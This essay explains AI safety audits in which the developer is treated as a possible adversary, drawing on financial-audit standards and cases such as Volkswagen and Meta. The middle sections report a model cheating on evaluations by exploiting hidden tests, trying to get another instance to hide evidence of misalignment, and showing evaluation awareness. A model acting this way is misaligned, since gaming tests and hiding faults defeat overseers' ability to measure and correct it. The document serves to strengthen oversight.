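# Treating the system developer as a possible adversary in AI safety audits

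## What an AI safety audit is and why the developer's honesty matters to it

In an AI safety audit, an outside party (the auditor) collects evidence about an AI system and the company that trains and controls it (the developer) to judge whether the company's safety claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, divides the job into verification, or checking whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, or measuring what a system or an organization does. The obvious precedent is financial auditing, where a company writes its own accounts and an independent firm checks them. The closest equivalent to the accounts in AI is the system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes around a release.

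A financial auditor who doubts a bank balance can write to the bank, but an auditor of an AI system usually has no outside party to check with. The developer holds the model, operates the service that runs it, keeps the records of its training and employs the people who know what happened. Most of what the auditor sees therefore comes through the developer, the party being audited.

### What the auditor looks at

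A trained model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Anyone who holds the weights can run, copy or alter the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training or later adjustment. A developer has many checkpoints, such as research versions, previews for partners and variants for particular customers. Users interact with a checkpoint through a larger system, which can include standing instructions (the system prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, tools, and rules that decide which of several models answers a request. Relaxing a filter or switching on a tool can change the risk even if the checkpoint stays the same, so an auditor needs to know about both the checkpoint and the system around it.

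An auditor's access to a system is usually described as black-box, white-box or gray-box. With black-box access, the auditor sends the system inputs and reads its outputs, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes between input and output) and the training process. Gray-box access falls between the two, and writers use the term differently. Brundage and colleagues include the chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses the term for server logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions. An audit report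 should therefore list what the auditor could access instead of saying only "gray-box". Some writers add a fourth category, outside-the-box access, for documents, source code and internal test results.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) records three positions: that black-box access is a necessary minimum, that it is too little for a rigorous audit, and that the answer depends on the question. It also cites a result in which white-box probes for deception only weakly beat black-box ones, so white-box access does not guarantee finding much more. Whatever the right amount, the developer's honesty matters because, as *AI Forensics* points out, anything deeper than black-box access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

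Where the auditor cannot look, the developer can give a representation, which is a formal statement that the auditor has not checked. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do autonomously, used a list of such statements in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to this "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the checklist's specific language among the things the public version of the assessment leaves out, so outside readers are relying on statements they cannot read in full.

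### One assessment from start to finish

METR's (2026) assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, is a fair example of a pre-release check, and METR is open about its terms.

Such an assessment starts when the developer decides to have one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which in practice leaves both choices to the developer. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days.

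An auditor also relies on the developer's word about which model version it is testing. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" one. Going by the name, the second has its safety guardrails off, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. An API alone does not prove which checkpoint is responding. The wrong model can respond even without bad intent. Brundage and colleagues describe providers swapping in weaker or compressed models when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluators.

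OpenAI also supplied the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for Codex (its coding-agent software), updated answers to a METR questionnaire, and accounts of internal incidents. METR does not list staff interviews among the materials it received. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the deeper pilots up to December 2025, they knew of one that included staff interviews. Developers also advise auditors. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on the same model's potential for biological misuse, notes that OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, while SecureBio kept control of its own methods.

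The central test was METR's suite of software tasks, which estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The test went badly because the model cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had run on the same agent software. In one task it packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR excludes the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). If METR counts them as successes, it exceeds 270 hours, far beyond what the suite can reliably measure.

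METR treated none of these figures from its own testing as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. From these it concluded that the model's software and research abilities are not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model does not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. These conclusions therefore depended partly on data from the developer.

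The developer can also control what the auditor publishes. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Both sides informally understood that the review was about confidentiality, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

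An assessor can also evaluate a model without the developer's involvement. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists several such assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models. An assessor working this way can publish without the company's approval but doesn't receive its incident reports.

### Error, selection and deception

Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with some kind of cyberattack, but the figure is misleading. This could have happened in three different ways, and a check that works against one may be useless against the others.

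A safety test result may be wrong because of an honest error. For example, the scoring script might count blank replies as refusals. The auditor can find this bug by rerunning the test and reading the transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replication reveals such faults, including mistakes in the original implementation, scoring methods with hidden biases, and results that vary widely with small changes in wording.

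A developer may disclose results selectively, for example by running five versions of a test and reporting only the most flattering. If the reported score is 99 percent, an auditor who reruns that version will also get 99 percent, because the score was accurate. It helps if auditors can see a list of every test the company ran, draw logs at random, and decide which of the company's systems to examine. Audits can also miss problems when nobody intends to deceive. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which an audit finds the flagship product well controlled and misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company, and they remark that people often end up auditing whatever is easiest to read without meaning to.

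The developer may instead be deceiving the auditor deliberately, by recognizing the auditor's account and sending its requests to a more cautious model. The rerun then gives 99 percent, and so does a new test the auditor wrote in private. Checking a random sample of logs doesn't help if the developer can rewrite them. The auditor needs evidence that the developer could not have influenced, or a way to send requests that the developer cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

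The third case is harder because a deceiver who knows the auditor's checks can prepare for them, unlike a bug. Financial auditors have long separated error from fraud for this reason, but Brundage and colleagues note that audits still have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They propose four assurance levels for AI audits, and the lower two assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025) also treats auditing for fraud as a separate task from general AI auditing, and finds little guidance on how to do it.

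An auditor can also reject a safety claim when every document is genuine. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. This criticism of the argument was not an accusation of wrongdoing.

### The model and the intruder

Even an honest developer may pass on a false conclusion if its model detects that it is being tested and behaves well only then. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether the model pursues goals its makers did not intend.

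Checking a model for hidden objectives is called alignment auditing. *AI Deception* (2025) sorts the methods into analyzing the training data, trying to draw the objective out through conversation, and inspecting weights or activations. If the model's weights are not public, the auditor needs the developer's help with the first and last methods. So an auditor who becomes more suspicious of the model usually depends more on the developer.

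The GPT-5.6 Sol assessment shows how much an audit can depend on the developer's honesty. The incidents that OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR itself saw substantial reasoning about the test environment. METR nonetheless found the overt misbehavior somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had refrained from training against the chain of thought, its monitoring had caught the incidents, and it had passed them on, which suggested that it would catch worse behavior too. This inference is reasonable, but it holds only if OpenAI reported what it found and described its training accurately. METR adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade the monitoring, and that ruling this out requires deeper access to internal systems than a traditional pre-release assessment provides.

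The remaining party is someone who tampers with the weights, the training data or the logs without the company's knowledge, either an employee or an outsider who has broken in. Here the developer is a victim, and will sign a false representation believing it to be true. The remedy is security that controls who can change what and ensures that changes leave a trace. In practice, the distinction between a rogue insider and a dishonest company is not always clear. Boeing employees acted as representatives of the US aviation regulator in certifying the 737 MAX, and Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 percent of them perceived undue pressure from management. If an employee softens a result under that sort of pressure, whether this counts as the company's deception is partly a matter of definition. When planning an audit, it is more useful to ask what each person could alter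 than whether the board knew.

### What "possible adversary" claims

Treating the developer as a possible adversary means designing the audit to withstand deception by the developer. Auditors can do this without accusing the developer or estimating how likely deception is, and they can still use the developer's evidence. Companies already hire penetration testers to attack their own networks, and Brundage and colleagues conclude from this practice that adversarial analysis does not require an adversarial relationship.

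Honest developers also have an interest in audits that can catch deception. If a deceptive developer would pass an audit just as surely as an honest one, passing gives outsiders no more reason to think a company is honest. An honest company would then have paid for an audit that does nothing to show its honesty.

The serious objection to treating the developer as a possible adversary is that access is voluntary. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise. An auditor who looks for fraud may not be invited back. METR also defends the GPT-5.6 Sol arrangement as a way to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. That seems a good reason to run cooperative assessments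 while the methods are young, but it doesn't justify drawing stronger conclusions from them than METR does.

The idea is older than the current audits. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues complained that outsiders could not tell whether AI developers followed their published ethics principles. They called for "verifiable claims", falsifiable statements that evidence can support or refute, and proposed third-party auditing, audit trails and secure hardware to support them. Researchers who study algorithm audits had meanwhile encountered a more acute form of the problem. These audits, which *Access Denied* (2025) calls the most common type, need little privileged access, and many test for discrimination. In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues used the word "fairwashing" for creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They showed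 that a company could do this by presenting a simpler, fairer-looking set of rules as the explanation of an unfair model's decisions. Miles Brundage, who was at OpenAI when the 2020 report appeared, had moved to the auditing organization AVERI by the time of the 2026 proposal. The proposal's highest assurance level is meant to rule out material deception by the company, but the proposal described that level as infeasible at the time.

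## Listing what the developer could do to mislead an audit

A threat model is a written statement of who might deceive the auditor, when they could act, what they could access or change, and what they know about the audit. Security engineers write one before they choose defenses, because nobody can judge a defense without knowing the attack. An auditor should likewise write one for each claim before choosing tests. For example, a developer's ability to rewrite its server logs matters a great deal to the claim "we had no serious incidents this year", but not to a test that the auditor runs on weights anyone can download.

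A threat model usually needs to be more specific than "the developer" about who might mislead an audit. In Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud, which the company admitted in a 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, the supervisors who directed the fraud ranked below the management board. Engineers under them objected in 2006, and an employee revealed the fraud in 2015 against instructions. The threat model for an AI company should therefore list who controls what, such as who can choose the checkpoint, edit the logs or prepare staff for interviews.

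The list should also include what the auditor takes for granted. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a way to grade audits of AI agents and states the assumptions behind it. One is that developers are truthful when they disclose which models and components a system descends from. That is a lot to assume about a possible adversary, but because the paper states the assumption, readers can decide whether to accept it.

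### When the developer can act

Volkswagen's deception began years before any regulator was suspicious. In 2006 the company was designing a diesel engine for the US market, and supervisors realized that it could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. Engineers working for them wrote software that recognized the official emissions test, so the car met the limits during the test but cut back its emissions controls on the road, where it sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's press release *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

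Volkswagen continued to deceive regulators while they investigated. In March 2014 its staff learned of a West Virginia University study that had tested three vehicles on the road and found that two emitted up to about 40 times the limit. California's regulator, working with the federal one, asked increasingly specific questions. Supervisors decided to hide the software "while appearing to cooperate", and employees blamed the high emissions on driving patterns and technical problems. Around the same time the company sent out a software update that it described as an improvement but that also made the cars better at recognizing the test. In August 2015 supervisors approved a script for the next meeting with California. An employee departed from it and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory.

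Even after that disclosure, Volkswagen employees had time to delete documents. On August 27, a company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check their files, which several of them understood as advice to delete. The order went out at headquarters on September 1. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many. An auditor that announces which records it wants and collects them two weeks later gives the developer the same opportunity to delete them.

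Volkswagen admitted that its deception was intentional. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*, the company pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods through false statements. It had agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

An AI developer can mislead an audit before, during and after it. Beforehand, the developer trains the model, chooses which checkpoint to submit and negotiates the dates. During the audit, it runs the service that answers the auditor, and it can change the system partway through. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of political polarization on Facebook during which the platform's algorithm changed without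 notice. Afterwards, the developer can retrain the model or loosen a filter while people are still citing the report.

The auditor needs these dates because whether a remedy works depends on when the deception happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish tampering with a record after it is committed from fabricating it beforehand. Committing a record means fixing it in a form that lets outsiders detect any later change. If Volkswagen's files had been committed in 2014, the deletions of 2015 would have left a visible gap. Committing the laboratory emissions results would not have helped, because they were already misleading when the car produced them.

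### What the developer can touch

Outsiders could test Volkswagen's cars on the road, which seriously limited what the company could hide. An AI developer that doesn't publish its weights keeps the model on its own computers, so it can alter nearly everything the auditor sees. The table below lists seven powers this gives the developer. The middle column describes a finding that would be worthless if the developer had used the power, and the last column lists what the auditor could still rely on.

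| Power | Finding it would make worthless | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Present a different model | "The model that users get failed our dangerous tasks" | A result about whichever model answered |
| Recognize the auditor's queries and answer them specially | "The model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests" | Any harmful answer the auditor did obtain |
| Choose which logs to show | "The logs contain no serious incident", and any rate the auditor calculates from them | The incidents that do appear |
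| Set the scope and dates | "The company's systems meet the standard" | A result about the chosen system on the chosen days |
| Redact documents | "Nothing in the documents contradicts the safety claim" | Problems described in the visible passages |
| Brief or silence staff | "The employees we interviewed had no concerns" | A concern that someone raised anyway |
| Run undisclosed systems | "We have reviewed every model with this ability" | Findings about the systems on the list |

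Much of the evidence an auditor can still trust is bad news for the developer. A company that wants to look safe has little reason to fake a harmful answer or invent an incident, so an auditor can believe reports of either even if it distrusts the rest. But this depends on which result the developer wants. A company trying to sell a model wants high scores, so in that case the good results are suspect.

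Meta had that second kind of motive with Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 the model took second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that the entry was an experimental version optimized for conversation, not the model Meta had released, and that Meta disclosed this only in fine print. A firm that chose Maverick for its ranking would have received a different model from the one ranked.

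Meta had broken no explicit rule, but LMArena complained that it should have made the customization clearer. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena announced that it had released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, would add the public version to the leaderboard and had changed its policy. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all types of custom variants. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate rumor that it had trained the models on test questions.

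Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds that, by his own account, he had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, which makes him a weaker witness than his job title suggests. Meta plainly meant to submit a special variant, since its own materials described one, but the claim that it meant to mislead anyone is an allegation.

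A developer that chooses what outsiders see can also mislead them by accident. Facebook gave Social Science One, a research consortium, data on how people interacted with links on its site, and said the data covered all its users. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that the data covered only about half of its US users, those whose political leanings were clear from the pages they engaged with. Dozens of papers had relied on the data, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

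*Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) recounts that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published on its most popular posts. Facebook apologized and, in a statement quoted in *Facebook admits it messed up again* (Towey), attributed the mistake to a technical issue. At least one researcher reportedly worried that the company was undermining the research on purpose.

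The corrected data count against that suspicion. An addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) lowers the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news from 10 percent to 7 percent after restoring the missing users. The error had made Facebook look worse on this measure, which the company would have had little reason to do deliberately, but researchers also took other measures from the data.

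This accident belongs in the same threat-model entry as a deliberate omission, because the researchers could not see from the data alone that half the population was missing. Giglietto's comparison would also have exposed a deliberate omission, unless Facebook had adjusted the public report to match. Allen and colleagues also had a second source, figures from the audience-measurement firm Nielsen, which let them check their main finding.

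Ghanem and Al-Bander make the more general point that an authentic record can cover less than a reader supposes. They cite a register of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. A correct digital signature on such a reading would authenticate only the part of the page that the instrument reached. They want the makers of each important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what they excluded and why. An auditor can ask the developer for the same three statements with every batch of logs. A dishonest developer might answer falsely, but that would be a specific lie that someone may later be able to disprove, not just an omission.

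A developer can conceal a system even when an auditor asks the right question. In January 2015 California's regulator refused to approve Audi's larger diesel engines for the next model year until Audi confirmed that they didn't share the problem found in the smaller ones. Audi employees gave that assurance on March 24, and the regulator approved the engines the next day. The larger engines also contained cheating software. In November, two months after admitting the fraud in the smaller engines, Volkswagen publicly denied that the larger ones had any forbidden software. Audi admitted 17 days later that they did. An auditor should be careful about assuming that a developer who confesses to one deception has disclosed everything.

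### What the developer knows and whether it can adapt

Volkswagen's engineers needed only public information to write software that detected emissions tests. US regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a laboratory rig with rollers, using published driving sequences, and the software checked for those sequences. Later the engineers also had it check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Measurements on the road exposed the cheating because the software classified those drives as ordinary driving.

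A developer may know only that an AI audit is coming, or it may know much more. It may know the questions in advance because they belong to a public benchmark, or it may see each question when it reaches the developer's servers. It may also know the pass mark, and therefore how much it would need to hide. The most important factor is whether the developer can respond to what it learns before the auditor draws a conclusion.

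Meta's handling of its Ad Library shows that a company can adapt to an audit without knowing the questions in advance. The library is a public, searchable database of ads on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters (2025) reported from internal company documents that Japanese regulators were using it in 2024 to look for scams, and that Meta feared Japan would force it to verify every advertiser. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most when looking for scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that appeared fraudulent. In one week near the end they found fewer than 100 such ads, and on the last four days none. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and its communications ministry declined to comment. Meta then built keyword lists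 for other countries, meant to mimic what regulators there might search for.

According to Meta documents quoted by Reuters, the aim was to make problematic ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesman Andy Stone argues that staff removed the ads from the platforms as well as the library, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. The case that Meta intended to mislead therefore rests on the company's own words as Reuters reported them.

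Stone is right that the deleted ads were gone. But the regulators were treating their searches as a sample of everything on the platforms, and the sample stopped being representative once staff had cleaned up those searches. The regulators could have tested this with search terms that nobody had used before. If scams were as common there as ever, the improvement was limited to the regulators' usual searches. The same test works for AI audits. Audits are meant to get developers to fix the flaws that auditors find, so a fix is a problem only if it covers the auditor's own questions but not similar ones.

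Godinot and colleagues, whose motivating example is the Ad Library, assume a stronger adversary. The provider in their setting sees every audit question and may change any answer, while leaving the public model untouched. A check that withstands this also withstands any more limited form of answer-changing. They study whether yes-or-no classifiers treat two groups equally, not dangerous abilities, but the concern carries over. A provider can pass by altering surprisingly few answers; a later section gives the arithmetic.

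The developer will probably guess most of the threat model even without seeing it, so it seems safer to write the document as though the developer will read it, and to keep secret only a few things that the auditor can replace, above all the specific questions. Earlier work that Godinot and colleagues review found that an auditor who already knows something about the true answers can detect manipulation, so long as the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. Once the auditor has sent its private questions through the developer's API, the developer has a copy, and later audits can't treat them as private.

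### A threat model for one claim

Suppose a developer claims that "this model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack". Before listing any threats, the auditor has to settle what the claim means. "Cannot" refers to ability rather than refusals, so the auditor needs to test the model with its safeguards off and with the tools a competent attacker would give it. "Serious help" needs a criterion, perhaps that the model lets people finish tasks they would otherwise fail. "This model" has to mean a named checkpoint and any versions the developer plans to release from it.

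The claim is negative, which largely determines the threat model, because the auditor's evidence will consist of tasks the model failed to complete. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, a leftover safeguard blocked it, the auditor had poor tools or too few attempts, or someone deliberately made it fail. A success is much easier to interpret. If the model carries out a serious attack in a test environment that the auditor controls, the claim is false, no matter who runs the servers.

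A first draft of the threat model might look like this:

| Part | Entry for this claim |
|---|---|
| Who | Managers with a release date to meet, and the engineers who set up the auditor's access. Deception by the model itself gets a separate entry. |
| When | Before testing, while the developer trains and chooses the checkpoint. During testing, while it runs the service. After testing, if it trains the model further or adds tools. |
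| What they can touch | The checkpoint, leftover safeguards, tools and computing budget; the company's own cyber test results; the list of related models; the choice of staff for interviews. |
| What they know | The auditor's identity and dates, every public benchmark, each private task once the auditor submits it, and probably the threshold for "serious". |
| What the auditor assumes | The developer cannot alter the auditor's own computers or notes, and has no informant on the auditor's staff. |

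The auditor can now consider how each of the seven powers would affect this claim. A different model, or special treatment of the auditor's requests, could overturn the main finding. An undisclosed system, such as a variant that the company has trained for security work and offers to selected customers, could leave the claim true of the tested checkpoint but give the public a false impression of what the company is releasing.

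Redaction matters mainly because it can hide the results of the company's own tests. The developer has probably measured the same ability with more time and better tools than the auditor will get, and its results may contradict the claim being audited. A complete list of those tests, including abandoned ones, might be more useful than another week of the auditor's own testing. Interviews with the people who ran the tests could also reveal the results, so the auditor should record who chose the interviewees and whether a manager or lawyer sat in.

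The developer's power to choose which user logs to share hardly matters here, because even a complete and accurate set of logs with no attacks in it wouldn't prove that the model couldn't have helped with one. The developer's control over timing matters more, because a model that fails at a task today might succeed after another month of training or with better tools. The auditor therefore needs to know what the developer plans to change before release. Inspecting the weights might reveal abilities that the tests missed, though researchers dispute which threat model applies to this.

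The entries that the auditor cannot check limit what it can conclude. Suppose the auditor has good evidence of which checkpoint answered its questions, but cannot look for undisclosed variants or follow later training. It can then report that this checkpoint, with these tools and this many attempts, did not complete these tasks on these dates. If it also has to take the developer's word for which checkpoint answered, it can report only that some model failed the tasks and that the developer identified it as this checkpoint.

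## How much deception an audit should be built to withstand

An auditor usually lacks the resources to guard against every deception in the threat model. Confirming which checkpoint answered the test questions may add only a little work, but ruling out a secret training run would mean tracking months of activity on the company's computers. The auditor, or whoever commissions the audit, therefore has to decide which deceptions the audit should withstand and which it will assume are not happening. They should decide separately for each claim, because a company with little reason to lie about its chatbot's refusal rate may have a strong reason to lie about a result that could block a release.

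### What the decision depends on

How much deception an audit should be built to withstand depends mostly on how much harm would follow if the claim being audited were false. Brundage and colleagues suggest less demanding audits where a mistaken conclusion would do little damage, and more demanding ones where the risk is a greater concern or the company has strong incentives to cut corners. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives lawmakers more specific criteria for deciding which systems need an outside check. The criteria include how severe and reversible the harm would be, how autonomously the system acts, how many people it affects, and whether they can contest its decisions. By these criteria, the same model might need outside verification when it screens job applicants but not when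 it drafts emails.

Whether a harm can be undone should probably count for more when the worry is deception, because a deceiver can also prolong the harm. Volkswagen's cars polluted for years before outsiders measured their emissions on the road. A false claim that a model cannot help with a biological weapon might be discovered only after someone had used the model to make one.

The developer's incentive and opportunity to deceive also matter. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. According to its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, people who commit fraud generally have a reason to do it (such as pressure from above), an opportunity, and a way of justifying it to themselves. The justification is easy to underrate because fraud need not start with a plan. A manager may see a misstatement as an aggressive reading of complicated rules,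 or as a temporary error that later results will correct. At an AI company, someone might report that a safety fix is in place because the engineers expect to finish it next week.

An auditor can judge the developer's incentive to deceive by asking what it would lose if the claim turned out to be false. A test result just below a threshold in the developer's own safety framework is a warning sign, since a small change could stop a release. The same company would gain little by falsifying a score far from the threshold. Developers also face more general financial pressure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in potentially major stock-market listings. The opportunity to deceive varies less from claim to claim. It is high for anything that happens inside the company, and lower for a public product that outsiders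 can test without asking.

A developer's history of concealment is a good reason for a deeper audit, but a clean record is no reason for a shallower one. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) took a similar view of past honesty when it revised its fraud standard in 2025. The old version required auditors to stay alert to fraud "notwithstanding" their past experience of management's honesty. IAASB staff explain in *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) that the board deleted that phrase because even mentioning past experience might weaken an auditor's skepticism, and it wanted a "fresh pair of eyes" on every audit. The revised standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), also requires audit teams to discuss any fraud at the company in the current or earlier years and to compare management's past estimates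 with what happened afterwards. An AI auditor could, with fairly little effort, compare old system cards with what people later learned about those models.

A developer that has reported several embarrassing incidents has a record of bad news, not of concealment. It may deserve more trust than a developer that has reported none, because the second developer may have had no incidents or may have hidden them.

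The auditor should also ask who will rely on the result. Kalkar and colleagues point out that companies building on someone else's AI model rarely have the information from its developer that they would need to evaluate it, so they can't easily catch an auditor's mistake. Readers of legally required audits have even less choice. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a statute requiring the largest developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California's September 2026 law lets the state designate verification organizations but does not require any developer to hire one. The most demanding reader would be a rival government that expects the other side to cheat.

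The remaining criterion is what the checking costs, which depends on how deep it goes.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence each audit's conclusions deserve. The costs below are their loose estimates, made "with very high uncertainty", and the readiness dates are their forecasts from January 2026.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
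|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a small number of months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access | API access to several checkpoints, with safety filters on or off; chain of thought; written representations; some key staff | Gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; past incidents; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams |
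| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems; abilities that need sophisticated prompting | Long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties; compromised hardware suppliers | Evasion methods that the designers never thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
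| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Achievable, with early pilots complete | Early to mid-2026, given investment | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 if large investments begin soon | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-1 they largely accept what it tells them. At AAL-2 they gather most of the evidence themselves, over months, but they still assume that the areas they sampled resemble the rest. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (the most capable systems), and they want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. A developer could therefore meet both recommendations while competently deceiving its auditors.

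An AAL-2 audit would probably still catch a careless attempt at deception. It includes a statistical comparison between the audited model and the one users get, which could expose a crude substitution, and it can reveal that a company published only its favorable test results. Each level is a package of checks, but an auditor can borrow one check from a higher level to protect one important claim. This is often the cheapest option, although the report then has to explain that only that claim received the extra protection.

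The pilots so far don't fit neatly into any level. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two in which outside evaluators worked inside a developer with access close to an employee's. At Anthropic, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. At OpenAI, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days investigating how the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. In both pilots, the evaluators saw more of the company's internal workings than an AAL-1 auditor would, but had far less time than the months AAL-2 calls for.

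AAL-3 auditors have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone skeptical enough to believe the company would exploit any opportunity to cheat would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

### What financial auditors and arms inspectors assume

The PCAOB defines professional skepticism, the attitude expected of financial auditors, as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. Under its older standard, *AS 1015*, the auditor "neither assumes that management is dishonest nor assumes unquestioned honesty". Under the current one, *AS 1000*, the auditor should not assume that management is honest or dishonest. The change is small, but the old wording seemed to let auditors start from a belief in honesty as long as they kept asking questions. Under *AS 2401*, auditors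 should also allow for the possibility of fraud, whatever they believe about management's integrity.

Financial auditors are less neutral about some parts of a company's accounts than others. Under ISA 240, they must presume a risk of fraud in how the company records its revenue. They must also treat management's power to override controls as a fraud risk and run certain tests for it, whatever they think of the managers. Some of their checks must be unpredictable, and the PCAOB's examples include counting cash without warning and observing inventory on unexpected dates. Since every company gets checks like these, no company has much reason to take offense. An AI auditor could do the same by verifying which checkpoint it tested and asking for the full list of internal tests in every audit, whoever the developer is.

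This attitude does not equip an auditor to catch a determined forger. The PCAOB acknowledges that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained to do so, and that collusion inside a company can make false evidence persuasive. The IAASB deleted a sentence from ISA 240 that let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to doubt them, but the same principle remains in ISA 200, a more general standard. An AI auditor with the same attitude may suspect an answer but have no way to check it, because there is usually no outside party, such as a bank, that can confirm it.

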